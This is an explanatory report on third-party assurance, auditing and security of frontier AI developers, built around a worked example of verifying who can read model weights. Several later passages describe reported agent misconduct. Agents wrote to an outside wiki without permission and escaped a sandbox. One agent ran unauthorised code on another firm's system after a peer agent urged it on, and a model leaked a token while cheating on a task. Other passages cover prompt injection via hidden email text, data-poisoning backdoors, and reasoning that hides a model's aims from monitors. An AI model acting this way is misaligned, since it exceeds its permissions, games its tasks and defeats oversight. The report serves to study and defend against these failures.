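# Third-party assurance and enforceable governance for AI systems

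## Who checks AI developers now

Third-party assurance of AI means that a qualified outsider examines the evidence behind a developer's claim and reaches a conclusion that others can rely on. Investors have long had something similar for company accounts, and shoppers for electrical goods, but it barely exists for advanced AI. A company may state that only named staff can read the files of its best model, or that it tested the model for dangerous abilities before release. A hospital, insurer or ministry that depends on such a statement mostly has to take the company's word for it. Enforceable governance means rules that place a duty on a named party. Outsiders can check whether that party complies, and someone has the power to punish or correct a breach.

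### Developers, models and weights

This section is about frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI as any general-purpose model or system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Frontier developers train such models from scratch or substantially extend the capabilities of existing ones. The definition excludes companies that only build products on somebody else's model. Several US state laws instead use a threshold based on computing power, at more than 10^26 operations in training. Brundage and colleagues prefer capability because it bears more directly on risk.

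A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs come out right. The weights contain most of what the developer paid for. The leading US developers mostly keep their weights on servers they control and sell only access. Customers send requests to the servers, which run the model and return answers. The developer can therefore refuse a request, keep a log or close an account.

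Someone who copies the weights has the model without any of these controls. The thief can run it on rented chips, retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and share it, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Theft therefore undoes safety work as well as costing money. Brundage and colleagues list it under information security, along with theft of customer data and sabotage of the model. They treat misuse as a separate risk, because a criminal can ask a public chatbot for help with a cyberattack or fraud without stealing the weights. Some developers publish their weights, so theft is not a concern for these open-weight models, and outsiders can study them without permission.

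### First, second and third parties

Milk testing illustrates the three kinds of checking. A dairy farmer who tests the milk before the tanker arrives is doing first-party checking, because the seller is checking its own goods. The processing plant that tests the same milk at its gate is doing second-party checking, because a buyer is checking a seller to protect itself. A food inspector who takes a random sample is doing third-party checking, because the inspector neither sells nor buys the milk. Brundage and colleagues describe this sequence in their account of food safety and argue that its strength is that the testers have different methods and incentives, so one will probably catch contamination that another misses.

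AI developers know their models best, but they also have the most to gain from passing an inspection. Outside inspectors have no stake in the result but see less of the evidence. Milk inspection has the same problem, where the farmer knows the herd and the inspector sees only samples. It is worse for AI because so much of the important information about a model is held inside the company that made it.

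Businesses do second-party checking when they test an AI model before adopting it. Those tests protect only that customer, who usually sees only the product. OpenAI and Anthropic have also assessed the safety of each other's systems, which doesn't fit well into first-, second- or third-party checking. A competitor is neither the developer nor its customer, but it isn't strictly a third party either, because it has a stake in the result.

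### The developers' own tests

AI developers do the deepest testing of their models themselves. Their staff choose which dangers to test for and can see the weights, training data and logs. The company then decides what to publish, usually in a system card, a document about the model's behaviour and risks that it issues with the model.

Internal teams have far more access than anyone else, and a good one will find things that no outsider could. But Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer competes on speed and market share while judging whether its own product is too risky to release, and that safety teams can come under pressure to narrow a test or sign off early. A reader of a system card cannot tell whether that happened. Reporting is uneven across developers and even between models from the same developer, and according to some analyses that Brundage and colleagues cite, its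 quality has fallen over time.

### Outside evaluators under contract

A few outside groups test models at developers' invitation. METR measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their users or testers. SecureBio focuses on biological risks and Irregular on cybersecurity. Each group negotiates a private contract with the developer that sets the scope of the test, the group's access, and its right to publish. Brundage and colleagues report that regulators and the public rarely see these terms. The developer has more say over them than the evaluator because it can decline to sign.

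Evaluators usually have black-box access, which means they send the model questions and read its answers. Testing before release seldom starts more than a few weeks before launch, and evaluators often get only days. The deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of at the end of 2025 was in a few pilots, where evaluators saw some internal documents, the model's written-out reasoning, and versions of the model without the usual refusals. They also had private assurances from the company on particular points and one staff interview. Evaluators can learn very little from one interview about how a company guards its model weights, which depends far more on people, permissions and access logs than on the model's outputs.

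Evaluators also face practical obstacles. Developers limit how many questions an evaluator may send per minute, sometimes to a very low number. They update a model halfway through a test, or switch to a weaker version without saying so when the servers are busy, so the evaluator may not know which model it has measured. Companies often decline to promise that they will not train on the test questions, and a model that has trained on them may score well because it has already seen them.

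How much the public learns about an outside test depends on the agreement between the developer and the tester. METR and Irregular have published accounts of some of their work. Google DeepMind frequently mentions outside testers without naming them, so outsiders can't ask those testers what they found or whether they are free to discuss it. The most promising case so far is METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models. Brundage and colleagues place it among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four proposed AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence an audit gives.

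These contracts are also the exception. Brundage and colleagues state that most third-party assessment rests on public information and on products that anyone can use. They take this from earlier work and give no figure, so "most" should be read as an informed judgement. Their own survey of practice up to December 2025 also found that most evaluators had the same access as an ordinary user. Where published sources ran out, they relied on their own experience. Several of them work at METR, Apollo Research and similar groups, so they know the practice first hand, but their organisations would also gain from more auditing.

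Public information rarely shows the exact conditions of a test, whether the result would hold in real use, or whether the company softened or withheld a bad finding. It is even less useful for judging security, since a public chatbot reveals almost nothing about who can copy the model's weights. Outsiders who get inside information have mostly used it to measure what models can do. Brundage and colleagues knew of no established precedent for outside assessment of a frontier developer's risk culture or internal processes.

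Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, co-founded the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in 2025 to change this. It launched in January 2026 together with the paper. Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes it as a think tank that aims to make third-party auditing of frontier AI effective and universal. AVERI plans some pilot audits but does not intend to become a large auditor. Its other work includes building audit tools, arguing for policies that raise demand for audits, and writing standards. Some of its staff helped write the first standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of third-party evaluators. Brundage calls it an early "bronze standard" that needs a more detailed successor.

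AVERI, an institute devoted to independent auditing, gets its money from foundations, individual donors, a company that works on insurance for AI, and some current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. No donor supplies a majority. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, which AVERI wants audited, have offered it credits for using their models.

### Government testers in the US and the UK

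The American government tests AI systems through a centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. The centre was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, with a focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The mandate also includes defending American technology against burdensome regulation abroad, which could conflict with the centre's role as an impartial inspector.

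In May 2026 the centre agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release, as NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records. Anthropic and OpenAI had signed earlier, and the centre had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that developers supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the models could do without them, and that the new agreements provide for work in classified environments. This is better access than most private evaluators get. The centre picks its tests within its national-security brief, but it can test only the models that developers choose to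 hand over.

Publication is now the weak point, because the centre seems to have stopped issuing the reports that a buyer of a leading American model would want to read. In June 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed accounts that the administration had told the centre to stop issuing public reports on the capabilities of leading models. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Some of the centre's work is still public. NIST still lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June, and has announced that the centre's draft guide to one kind of evaluation is open for comment until February 2027.

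The centre's standing inside government is also uncertain. It receives $10 million a year and has no permanent head. One director arrived in April 2026 and left within days, and the successor stayed a few months. Two former officials told the Associated Press, in the story ABC News carried, that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. Critics fear that politics could alter or mute the centre's findings. Others think that being closer to the president might bring it prominence and perhaps money.

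Britain's AI Security Institute has about eight times the American centre's budget. Brundage and colleagues credit pre-release tests by the two bodies with finding safety problems that developers then fixed, which is the best evidence in their account that outside testing has any effect. But despite its budget and record, the British institute still relies on developers to share their models voluntarily. In September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports that neither company would give the institute its new models to test. This was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

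### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump added another federal review on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under the order, federal agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' ability to carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency, after consulting other officials, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government select these partners together so that, for instance, operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early.

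Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the model's release to those partners, which can be well before its public release. Press accounts often describe them simply as the 30 days before release. The developer may decline at every step, and the order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. Three weeks after the order was signed, *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reported that the White House was still urging Meta to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others had done.

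The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the framework, and they had finished by 3 August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people familiar with the discussions who said that only participating companies would get the details. Forlini (2026) also describes a text known only to a select group of companies. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The government therefore sets the scope of the review in secret, the developer decides whether to take part, and nondisclosure terms cover the access. Even if a hospital or an insurer learns that a model went through the review, it has no published threshold for interpreting the outcome.

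Section 3 of the order also has no provision for examining how well a developer protects its model weights on its own servers. The benchmark measures what a model could do to other people's computers, and the terms on confidentiality and insider risk apply to the government's access to the model. The unpublished framework may go further.

### Three questions

Except for tests that anyone can run on a public product, all of these arrangements let the developer decide whether the checking takes place. Replacing that discretion with a stronger system raises three questions. The first is what assurance would involve, including which claims an assessor should check, what the assessor would have to see, and how much confidence the work could justify. The second is what makes governance enforceable, a current issue now that the White House has a voluntary safety pact with leading developers while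 Illinois has passed a law requiring outside audits. The third is which of the standards, certificates and bodies for overseeing inspectors that other industries have built over decades could support the auditing of an AI developer.

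## What assurance is, and how it differs from testing, auditing and certification

The main standard for assurance on anything other than company accounts is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), published by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes standards for accountants around the world. Assessors can apply it to a sustainability report, for example, or to compliance with a law. Nothing in it is specific to AI.

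The standard is old but still in force. Amendments by the IAASB (2026) on the use of outside experts apply to assurance work that begins on or after 15 December 2026. The IAASB does not seem to be planning an AI version soon. Its *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) includes only some information gathering on further subjects for assurance, and the one example it gives is the digital tagging of company reports.

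### The parts of an assurance engagement

An engagement under ISAE 3000 has at least three parties. The responsible party, here the developer, answers for whatever is being examined. The assessor gathers evidence and reaches a conclusion. The users base decisions on that conclusion, as an insurer does when it sets a premium. The assessor cannot be the responsible party or a user. The developer may be a user but not the only one, because the aim is to give somebody else confidence. The developer may also hire the assessor.

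These parties need a claim to work on, which the IAASB distinguishes from the thing the claim is about. For example, "only 40 named staff can read the weights" is a claim about a company's control over its weights. Often the company makes the claim and the assessor checks it, which accountants call an attestation engagement. In a direct engagement, the assessor also takes the measurement on which the claim is based.

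The assessor judges the claim against criteria, which must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Reliable criteria lead different assessors to much the same result on the same facts. "Access is suitably restricted" is not a reliable criterion, because one assessor might accept 400 people having access and another might object to 40. Users must also be able to see the criteria, a requirement the White House's testing framework does not meet because it is unpublished.

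The assessor decides what to examine and needs enough evidence of good enough quality to support a conclusion. Before accepting the work, the assessor must expect to be able to get that evidence. If the client restricts the scope so tightly that no conclusion will be possible, the assessor must decline the work unless a law requires it. Many of the contracts that outside evaluators now sign let them do little more than query the model, which is too little to support a conclusion about a security claim.

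The last part is a written report that identifies the claim, the criteria and the level of assurance, summarises the work, and gives the conclusion separately from any recommendations. A badge on a website is not enough unless the reader can also read the report it is based on.

### Reasonable and limited assurance

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level and states an opinion in positive form: "In our opinion", the company's statement is fair "in all material respects". For limited assurance, the assessor does less work, accepts more risk, and states a conclusion that is negative in form: "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" that the statement is materially wrong.

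The wording reflects how much work the assessor has done. An assessor giving limited assurance may rely mostly on asking staff questions and looking for odd patterns in the data, and may test few or none of the company's controls. For reasonable assurance, the assessor must examine how the relevant controls are designed and check that they exist, which takes more than asking the people in charge. If the conclusion depends on those controls, the assessor must also test whether they work.

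Limited assurance can be anything from a little more than trivial to just short of reasonable assurance, and the conclusion is always worded as "nothing has come to our attention". Readers can't judge from that phrase how hard the assessor looked, so the IAASB requires the report to describe the work and to warn that the assurance is substantially lower than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. An assessor who finds something suspicious has to pursue it until the matter is settled.

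An assessor who cannot get enough evidence for reasonable assurance is not allowed to switch to the weaker level, limited assurance, for that reason. Otherwise, a developer could withhold its access logs and still get a clean limited-assurance report.

Even reasonable assurance is not certainty, because assessors test samples, controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. The IAASB does not set a percentage for limited or reasonable assurance and leaves the judgement to the assessor. Brundage and colleagues use a finer scale of four AI Assurance Levels.

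### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a developer tells an insurer that only 40 named staff can read the weights of its best model, and hires a security firm to give reasonable assurance that this is true.

The assessor first makes the claim precise. It has no dates, so the parties agree that it covers January to June. "The weights" might mean only the file used to serve customers, or might include backups, copies at a cloud provider and partly trained versions saved during training. "Read" might include loading the weights through a program that runs the model, in which case the engineer who controls that program might count too. There may also be an administrator who has no access today but could grant it to himself in a minute, and leaving him out would lower the count but make the claim nearly worthless.

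The criteria record these decisions. They might state that someone can read the weights if they have permission to open any full copy, or could get that permission without a second person's approval. Two assessors could apply this rule to the same company and produce the same list of people. The insurer receives the rule with the report.

The assessor then gathers evidence. A list of 40 names from the security department only repeats the claim, so she has to find out where every copy of the file is stored, export the permissions from each system, and trace each group and shared account to actual people. She compares the result with the 40 names and with staff records, since someone who has left may still have a working account. Because the claim covers six months, she also samples the logs for earlier dates and tests whether the approval procedure worked when people asked for access. She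 might ask an engineer who is not on the list to try to open the file. Near the end, she asks management to confirm in writing that it has handed over everything relevant.

For limited assurance, she might instead interview the security team, compare one month's permissions with the list, and follow up anything odd.

An error is material if it could reasonably change what the users decide. Leaving out a forty-first person who could have stolen the model would be material to the insurer, but misspelling a name would not. The table shows how different findings would lead to different conclusions.

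| What the assessor finds | Type of conclusion | What the insurer learns |
|---|---|---|
| The 40 names match the permissions on every system for the full six months | Unmodified, reasonable assurance | In the assessor's opinion, the statement is fair |
| Interviews and one month of records turn up no mismatch | Unmodified, limited assurance | The assessor came across nothing to suggest that the statement is wrong |
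| Three contractors could open one backup for two weeks | Qualified | The statement is fair except for that backup |
| Hundreds of engineers could give themselves access | Adverse | The statement is not fair |
| The company refuses to release most of its permission records | Disclaimer | The assessor cannot reach a conclusion |

Even the best of these results is narrow. The insurer cannot learn from it whether 40 people are too many or whether one of them would take a bribe, and it covers nothing after June. Criteria about permissions would also miss theft by a hacker who gets in through a software flaw, because the hacker has no entry in the permission records. Proposed security levels for weights deal with such attackers, and an insurer worried about hackers needs assurance on a different claim.

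### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

An evaluation is a test of what an AI model can or will do. Even a scientifically excellent evaluation may have no bearing on the 40 names.

In red teaming, testers act as attackers, who may try to trick a model into giving dangerous help or to steal a company's model weights. One successful break-in refutes a claim that no unauthorized person can get in. A failed attempt is weaker evidence that the claim is true, since a better team, or the same team with more time, might have succeeded. Red teaming can therefore supply good evidence for an assurance conclusion, but somebody still has to weigh it alongside the other evidence.

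An audit is broader than a test. Brundage and colleagues describe it as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to provide assurance. Assurance is what users get from the audit.

In frontier AI auditing, as they define it, a third party rigorously verifies a developer's safety and security claims and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. Both tasks require deep and secure access to non-public information. A developer's claims can be true even when its practices fall short of a standard. For example, an auditor might verify that exactly 40 people can read the model weights, then find that a good security standard would allow only ten. A developer that can choose its own claims has an obvious reason to prefer verification alone.

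*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert et al., 2026) defines the terms differently, treating audit as one part of assurance. In the paper's usage, an audit examines a system's results, mostly after release, and looks for faults. Assurance also examines how the developers built the system, takes place throughout development and helps them improve. Early, constructive checking has clear advantages, but it brings the assessor close to consulting, which ISAE 3000 excludes from assurance. The accountants' code of ethics also lists self-review as a threat to objectivity, so a firm that designed a developer's access controls should not vouch for them.

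### Internal audit, certification and safety cases

Internal auditors check a company's own controls and report to the board, which gives them some independence from the managers they examine. Listed companies and banks have them as a matter of course. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, sort the possible work into three levels:

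- Model-level audits cover dangerous capabilities and whether safeguards such as refusals work.
- System-level audits cover access controls, logging, incident response and the protection of weights.
- Governance-level audits cover board oversight, safety committees and decisions to release a model.

The 40-staff claim is a system-level claim. Gomez and colleagues expect system-level findings to stay valid longer than findings about models, because access systems change more slowly than the tricks people use to get past a model's refusals. They also expect system-level audits to cost less, since ordinary IT and security auditors already have most of the skills. They base both expectations on argument and earlier literature, not on a trial at a developer.

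Internal auditors can in principle see everything, which is a large advantage over outsiders. But an insurer that relies on their report is still taking the company's word. Under ISAE 3000, an outside assessor can use the internal auditors' work after checking their objectivity, competence and methods, which could avoid much duplication.

Certification is a formal statement by an outside body that a product, person or management system meets a standard. Several AI developers hold security certificates. An insurer may learn from a certificate for a security management system that the company has a procedure for granting and removing access, but the certificate does not show how many people have access under that procedure.

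A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer usually writes it. Its main claim might be that theft of the model's weights is unlikely enough to accept, supported by claims that only 40 named staff can read the weights, that the company has vetted all of them, and that an alarm goes off if anyone copies the file. An assessor could give assurance on any one of these claims. Assessing the whole argument is harder, because the supporting claims could all be true without being enough to establish the main claim, for example if a thief could walk out with a backup drive.

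### Three borderline cases

An outside laboratory runs a benchmark on a new model and reports a score of 62%. Accountants call such work agreed-upon procedures, in which the parties agree on the steps in advance and the outsider reports the findings without drawing a conclusion. The reader has to judge whether 62% is dangerous and whether the benchmark measures anything that matters. The laboratory would be giving assurance if it decided for itself how much testing was enough and then concluded, against criteria that users could read, whether the developer's statement about the model was correct.

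A company's own system card contains claims, often with a lot of evidence, and may be entirely accurate. An assessor could use it as input for assurance, but it is not assurance by itself because no assessor has evaluated it. Hiring an assessor would not relieve the company of its duty to get the card right, since under ISAE 3000 whoever makes a statement needs a reasonable basis for it before the assessment begins.

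The hardest case is an expert review whose text the company may edit. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. They also accept that outsiders may get only a summary or a redacted version while the board gets the full report. The conclusion is still the expert's if the company only corrects the name of a server or blacks out a description of its alarm system. But if the company can soften the conclusion, users are reading the company's opinion under the expert's name. Users cannot tell from the published text which kind of review they are reading, so they need to know what the contract lets the company change.

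### What developers want from outside assessors

Leading developers have described their own practice through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) lists three functions of outside assessment: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

In confirmation, outsiders check the developer's own work. They may rerun its tests, especially where a result falls close to a danger threshold, which can expose coding mistakes or scores that change with small differences in wording. They may review the method, for example whether a hacking puzzle measures real offensive ability. Or they may examine all the reasoning from test results to a safety conclusion, including a safety case. Typical flaws in this reasoning are circular arguments, selective use of results, and treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum concedes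 that documents show the system a company intended to build, not necessarily the one it runs.

For robustness, outsiders use their own methods, such as METR's tests of autonomous work, Apollo Research's tests for scheming, and red teaming. For supplementation, specialists such as biologists design tests for a developer that lacks the expertise or staff to do so itself.

Confirmation comes closest to assurance, because the developer makes a claim and an outsider checks it. Robustness work can provide strong evidence for a conclusion. Supplementation is not assurance, since the outsider is helping the responsible party do its own job. The Forum's report leaves out auditing and regulatory compliance, and the claims it discusses are about what models can do and whether their safeguards work. None of the three functions, as the report describes them, would involve examining the list of 40 names.

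The Forum also wants assessors to receive only the minimum information necessary, whereas the IAASB suggests that an assessor seek agreement to see all relevant information and to speak to staff without restriction. Developers have good reason to protect weights and training data, but the Forum's rule would leave them in control of access, as today's contracts do.

### A prototype tried on two systems

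Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University have developed a procedure that an outside assessor could follow. It starts with a responsibility matrix, a grid that sets six groups of people (leaders, designers, developers, deployers, end users and affected communities) against the stages of a system's life, from the decision to build it through to monitoring it in use. The assessor works out how much responsibility each group had at each stage, and therefore whom to ask about what.

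The assessor follows an interview protocol, asking leaders, for example, which alternatives to AI they considered, and asking deployers how they would know when to withdraw the model. The assessor also collects data, code, models and documents, then uses a maturity matrix to grade each aspect of the system as lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. The process people followed and the outcome get separate grades, so a team could get a good grade for careful planning and a poor one for a tool that does not fit the way its users work.

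The report template has four overall grades. The lowest means the assessor did not get enough access to judge, much like a disclaimer under ISAE 3000. The other three are failing to meet baseline expectations, meeting them without evidence of best practice, and meeting best practice.

The researchers tried the procedure on two systems, each at an organisation with more than 1,000 employees. The first tagged business documents at a private firm, which had already shut it down. They interviewed four people there. The second was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. They interviewed seven people about it. They also gave six experts a ten-minute presentation of the procedure and asked for their views.

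The interviews revealed problems. The document tool existed largely because leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. One of its designers described it as "building something that no one was asking for". An end user of the housing tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. Most of the experts thought the procedure was comprehensive and easy to learn, though some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements.

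This is encouraging but thin evidence. The researchers applied the procedure themselves. They used interviews from the first system to design the maturity matrix, then tried the matrix on that same system. They found the experts through their own contacts and by referral. PwC, which sells assurance, and NIST helped to fund the work. Kim and colleagues call the results exploratory and do not claim the procedure makes AI systems better.

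The most serious gap is that they collected no data, model results or documents from either system, so they tested the interviews but hardly tested the half of the procedure that deals with outcomes. Under ISAE 3000, asking people questions would not be enough for reasonable assurance. An assessor who checked the 40-staff claim this way would learn what the security team believed about its permissions without seeing the permissions themselves.

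Frontier developers pose a further difficulty. One expert found the procedure less applicable to the general-purpose AI that these developers build. Another expert could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance.

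## What has to be secured, and what could count as proof

The claim about 40 named staff covers only the weights and one way of losing them. AI security as a whole means protecting a developer's models, data, computers and products from theft, tampering, disruption and unauthorised use. It is separate from the safety of a model's behaviour, which is about whether the model does harm when nobody has interfered with it. A medical chatbot that recommends a fatal dose is unsafe even if no intruder has ever reached its servers, and a harmless translation model can be easy to steal.

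### Where security and safety meet

The distinction helps a company decide whom to hire, since a specialist in access controls may know little about testing a chatbot. In practice the two subjects often overlap. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its refusals. An outsider can also attack a model's security by hiding instructions in a web page that it will read, which makes the model behave badly. In 2026, models also got past OpenAI's security controls with no outsider involved.

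OpenAI was slow to treat misalignment, which is behaviour that departs from what the developers intended, as a security matter. In May and June 2026 its agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps, wrote to an outside wiki without permission. SiliconANGLE reports that the company classed this as research because it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". The label matters because a research finding is written up for publication, without the urgent response that a security incident normally gets.

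An audit can have the same problem. Brundage and colleagues sort the risks into misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as addiction to AI. An agent that breaks out of a test and into another company's computers belongs under both unintended behaviour and information security. If a developer hires a different firm to audit each category, either firm could reasonably leave the case to the other.

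### Model weights

A hacker, a bribed employee or a foreign intelligence service might try to copy a model's weights. To prevent this, developers usually keep few copies, encrypt them, restrict who can open them, and limit how much data can leave the servers that hold them. A frontier model's weights are very large, so a tight limit on outgoing data can stretch a theft from minutes to weeks, during which someone may notice it.

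Besides tracing copies and permissions, as with the 40 names, an assessor could read the traffic limits from the machines themselves and have testers try to smuggle out a dummy file the same size as the model. These checks don't prove that only the developer has the model, because a skilled thief would copy it without removing the original and may delete the log.

Even perfect protection of the file of model weights would not prevent distillation, in which a rival sends the public product a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. This transfers much of the original model's ability without access to its weights. OpenAI looks for customers who do this, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

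### RAND's five security levels

How well a developer should guard its model weights depends on who it expects to try to steal them. In its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, the American research organisation RAND defines each security level (SL) by the strongest attacker that the defences would probably stop. It describes attackers by the people, time and money they could spend on a single operation.

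| Level | Attacker the defences should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state cyber agency on a routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
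| SL5 | One of the most capable such agencies, on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The lower levels mostly require measures that any careful technology company takes. The upper levels require much more, including strict isolation of the machines that hold the weights. RAND concluded in 2024 that stopping the most capable states would take years of further investment.

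Developers use the scale mainly as a shared vocabulary. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends security roughly in line with SL2 for models that could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, and higher levels for models that could speed up or automate AI research. Anthropic instead describes attackers directly, saying that the security standard it first applied in May 2025 is meant to stop criminal groups and most insiders, but not the most sophisticated state attackers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI likewise asks companies to specify the attackers they defend against.

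RAND does not inspect developers, so a company that cites a level is rating itself. "Roughly in line with SL3" is also too vague for an assessor to test. If the company listed the measures it has adopted, an assessor could check each one, but the level would still be a prediction about an attack that has not happened. A developer could test a lower level by paying ten professionals to attack its systems for three months, but testing SL5 would take a thousand people several years, and nobody is going to hire them.

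The scale may also be out of date. It rates attackers by their headcount and budget, but in July 2026 AI agents found and exploited previously unknown software flaws within days. A ten-person criminal gang with agents that capable may be more dangerous than the one RAND had in mind for SL3. The levels also cover only the theft of weights, so a company at SL4 could still lose its customers' data or train its next model on files that somebody has tampered with.

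### Training data and code

Competitors would like to read a developer's training data and code, but tampering with them may do more damage than theft. Through data poisoning, an attacker who can add examples to the data may be able to teach the model a hidden behavior, such as writing insecure software whenever a certain phrase appears. Changing a few lines of the training code could do similar harm.

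The usual defence is to require a second person's approval for every change and to keep a fingerprint of each file, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. An assessor can sample the changes, look for the approvals, and recompute the fingerprints. If the fingerprints match, nobody has altered the files since the company recorded them, but they will also match if a downloaded web page was already poisoned. Testing the finished model is of limited help, because the tester would have to guess the phrase that triggers the hidden behaviour.

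Secrets in code can also leak without anyone stealing them. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that one of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task.

### Computers, staff and suppliers

An intruder who controls the computers a company uses to train its models may be able to reach everything else. Companies therefore divide their networks, give each program as few permissions as possible, install security updates quickly and keep logs. They run risky programs in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that should keep the program from affecting anything outside it. An assessor can check these measures by exporting the settings, sampling the logs and hiring people to attack the system.

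All of that can look fine while a weakness goes undetected. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox that its agents escaped in July, according to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026). The agents combined previously unknown flaws, and scanners mostly look for known ones.

Staff are a threat when somebody bribes, blackmails or tricks them. The standard precautions are vetting, separate approval for sensitive access, and quick removal of access when people leave. An assessor can compare staff records with working accounts, as in the example of the 40 names, but this does not reveal bribery. The records now need to include software too. When OpenAI's employees start using a new model in their daily work, it can reach the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and internal systems, 日本時事新聞 reports. An assessor who compares permissions only with the personnel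 file will not find a name to match the model's account.

Protecting customers' data also depends on a company's suppliers. In November 2025 an attacker got into Mixpanel, an analytics firm that OpenAI used, and exposed limited information about customers who build on OpenAI's models. OpenAI stressed that nobody had breached its own systems, according to BeyondMachines' *OpenAI reports third party data breach affecting API Users*. The claim "our systems are secure" could therefore have stayed true even as customers' details leaked.

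A developer can limit the risk from suppliers by sending them less data and by asking them for certificates under standards such as ISO 27001. An assessor should be wary of the developer's list of suppliers and could compare it with the payments ledger, which can reveal suppliers the developer forgot to list. Beyond that, she can see only what the contracts allow, and she will probably have no contact with the suppliers' own suppliers.

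### The product and instructions hidden in its input

Customers attack the deployed product by stealing accounts, talking the model out of its refusals, and distillation. Strangers can also attack it through prompt injection. Suppose an assistant can read a user's email and send replies. A stranger sends the user an email with a hidden instruction, written in white text on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to another address. The assistant receives the user's request and the stranger's email as one stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which parts are instructions and which are only material to read.

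Developers train models to ignore injected instructions and add filters to detect them, but limiting the damage an injection can do is more reliable. If the assistant cannot send anything until the user presses a button, a successful injection produces a strange draft but cannot send the invoices on its own. An assessor can check that limit by reading the assistant's permissions and trying to get around them.

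Evidence about the filter is weaker. If it stops 99 per cent of the attacks in a test, a stranger who can send 1,000 similar emails should expect about ten to get through, and a stranger who invents a new trick may get many more through. The figure also goes out of date when the company changes the model or connects it to another tool.

The July incident showed a similar weakness, but it involved other agents instead of the stranger. OpenAI found that its agents did not consistently distrust goals that other agents passed to them. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on an outside company's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

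### Models at work before release

A new model can spend months inside the company before any customer sees it. During that time, it may not have finished its safety training, and staff may switch off its refusals to find out what it can do. Thieves would want it for the same reasons they would want a released model, and the model can also do damage itself.

The usual protections are a sandbox, automated monitoring and a review before the model gets wider access. To check whether the monitoring covers every run, an assessor could take the records of which chips were busy and when, and ask what each was doing, rather than rely on the company's list of monitored runs. Full coverage would still leave some doubt, since monitors partly rely on the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Fortune (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others showing that this text does not always reflect the model's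 real aims.

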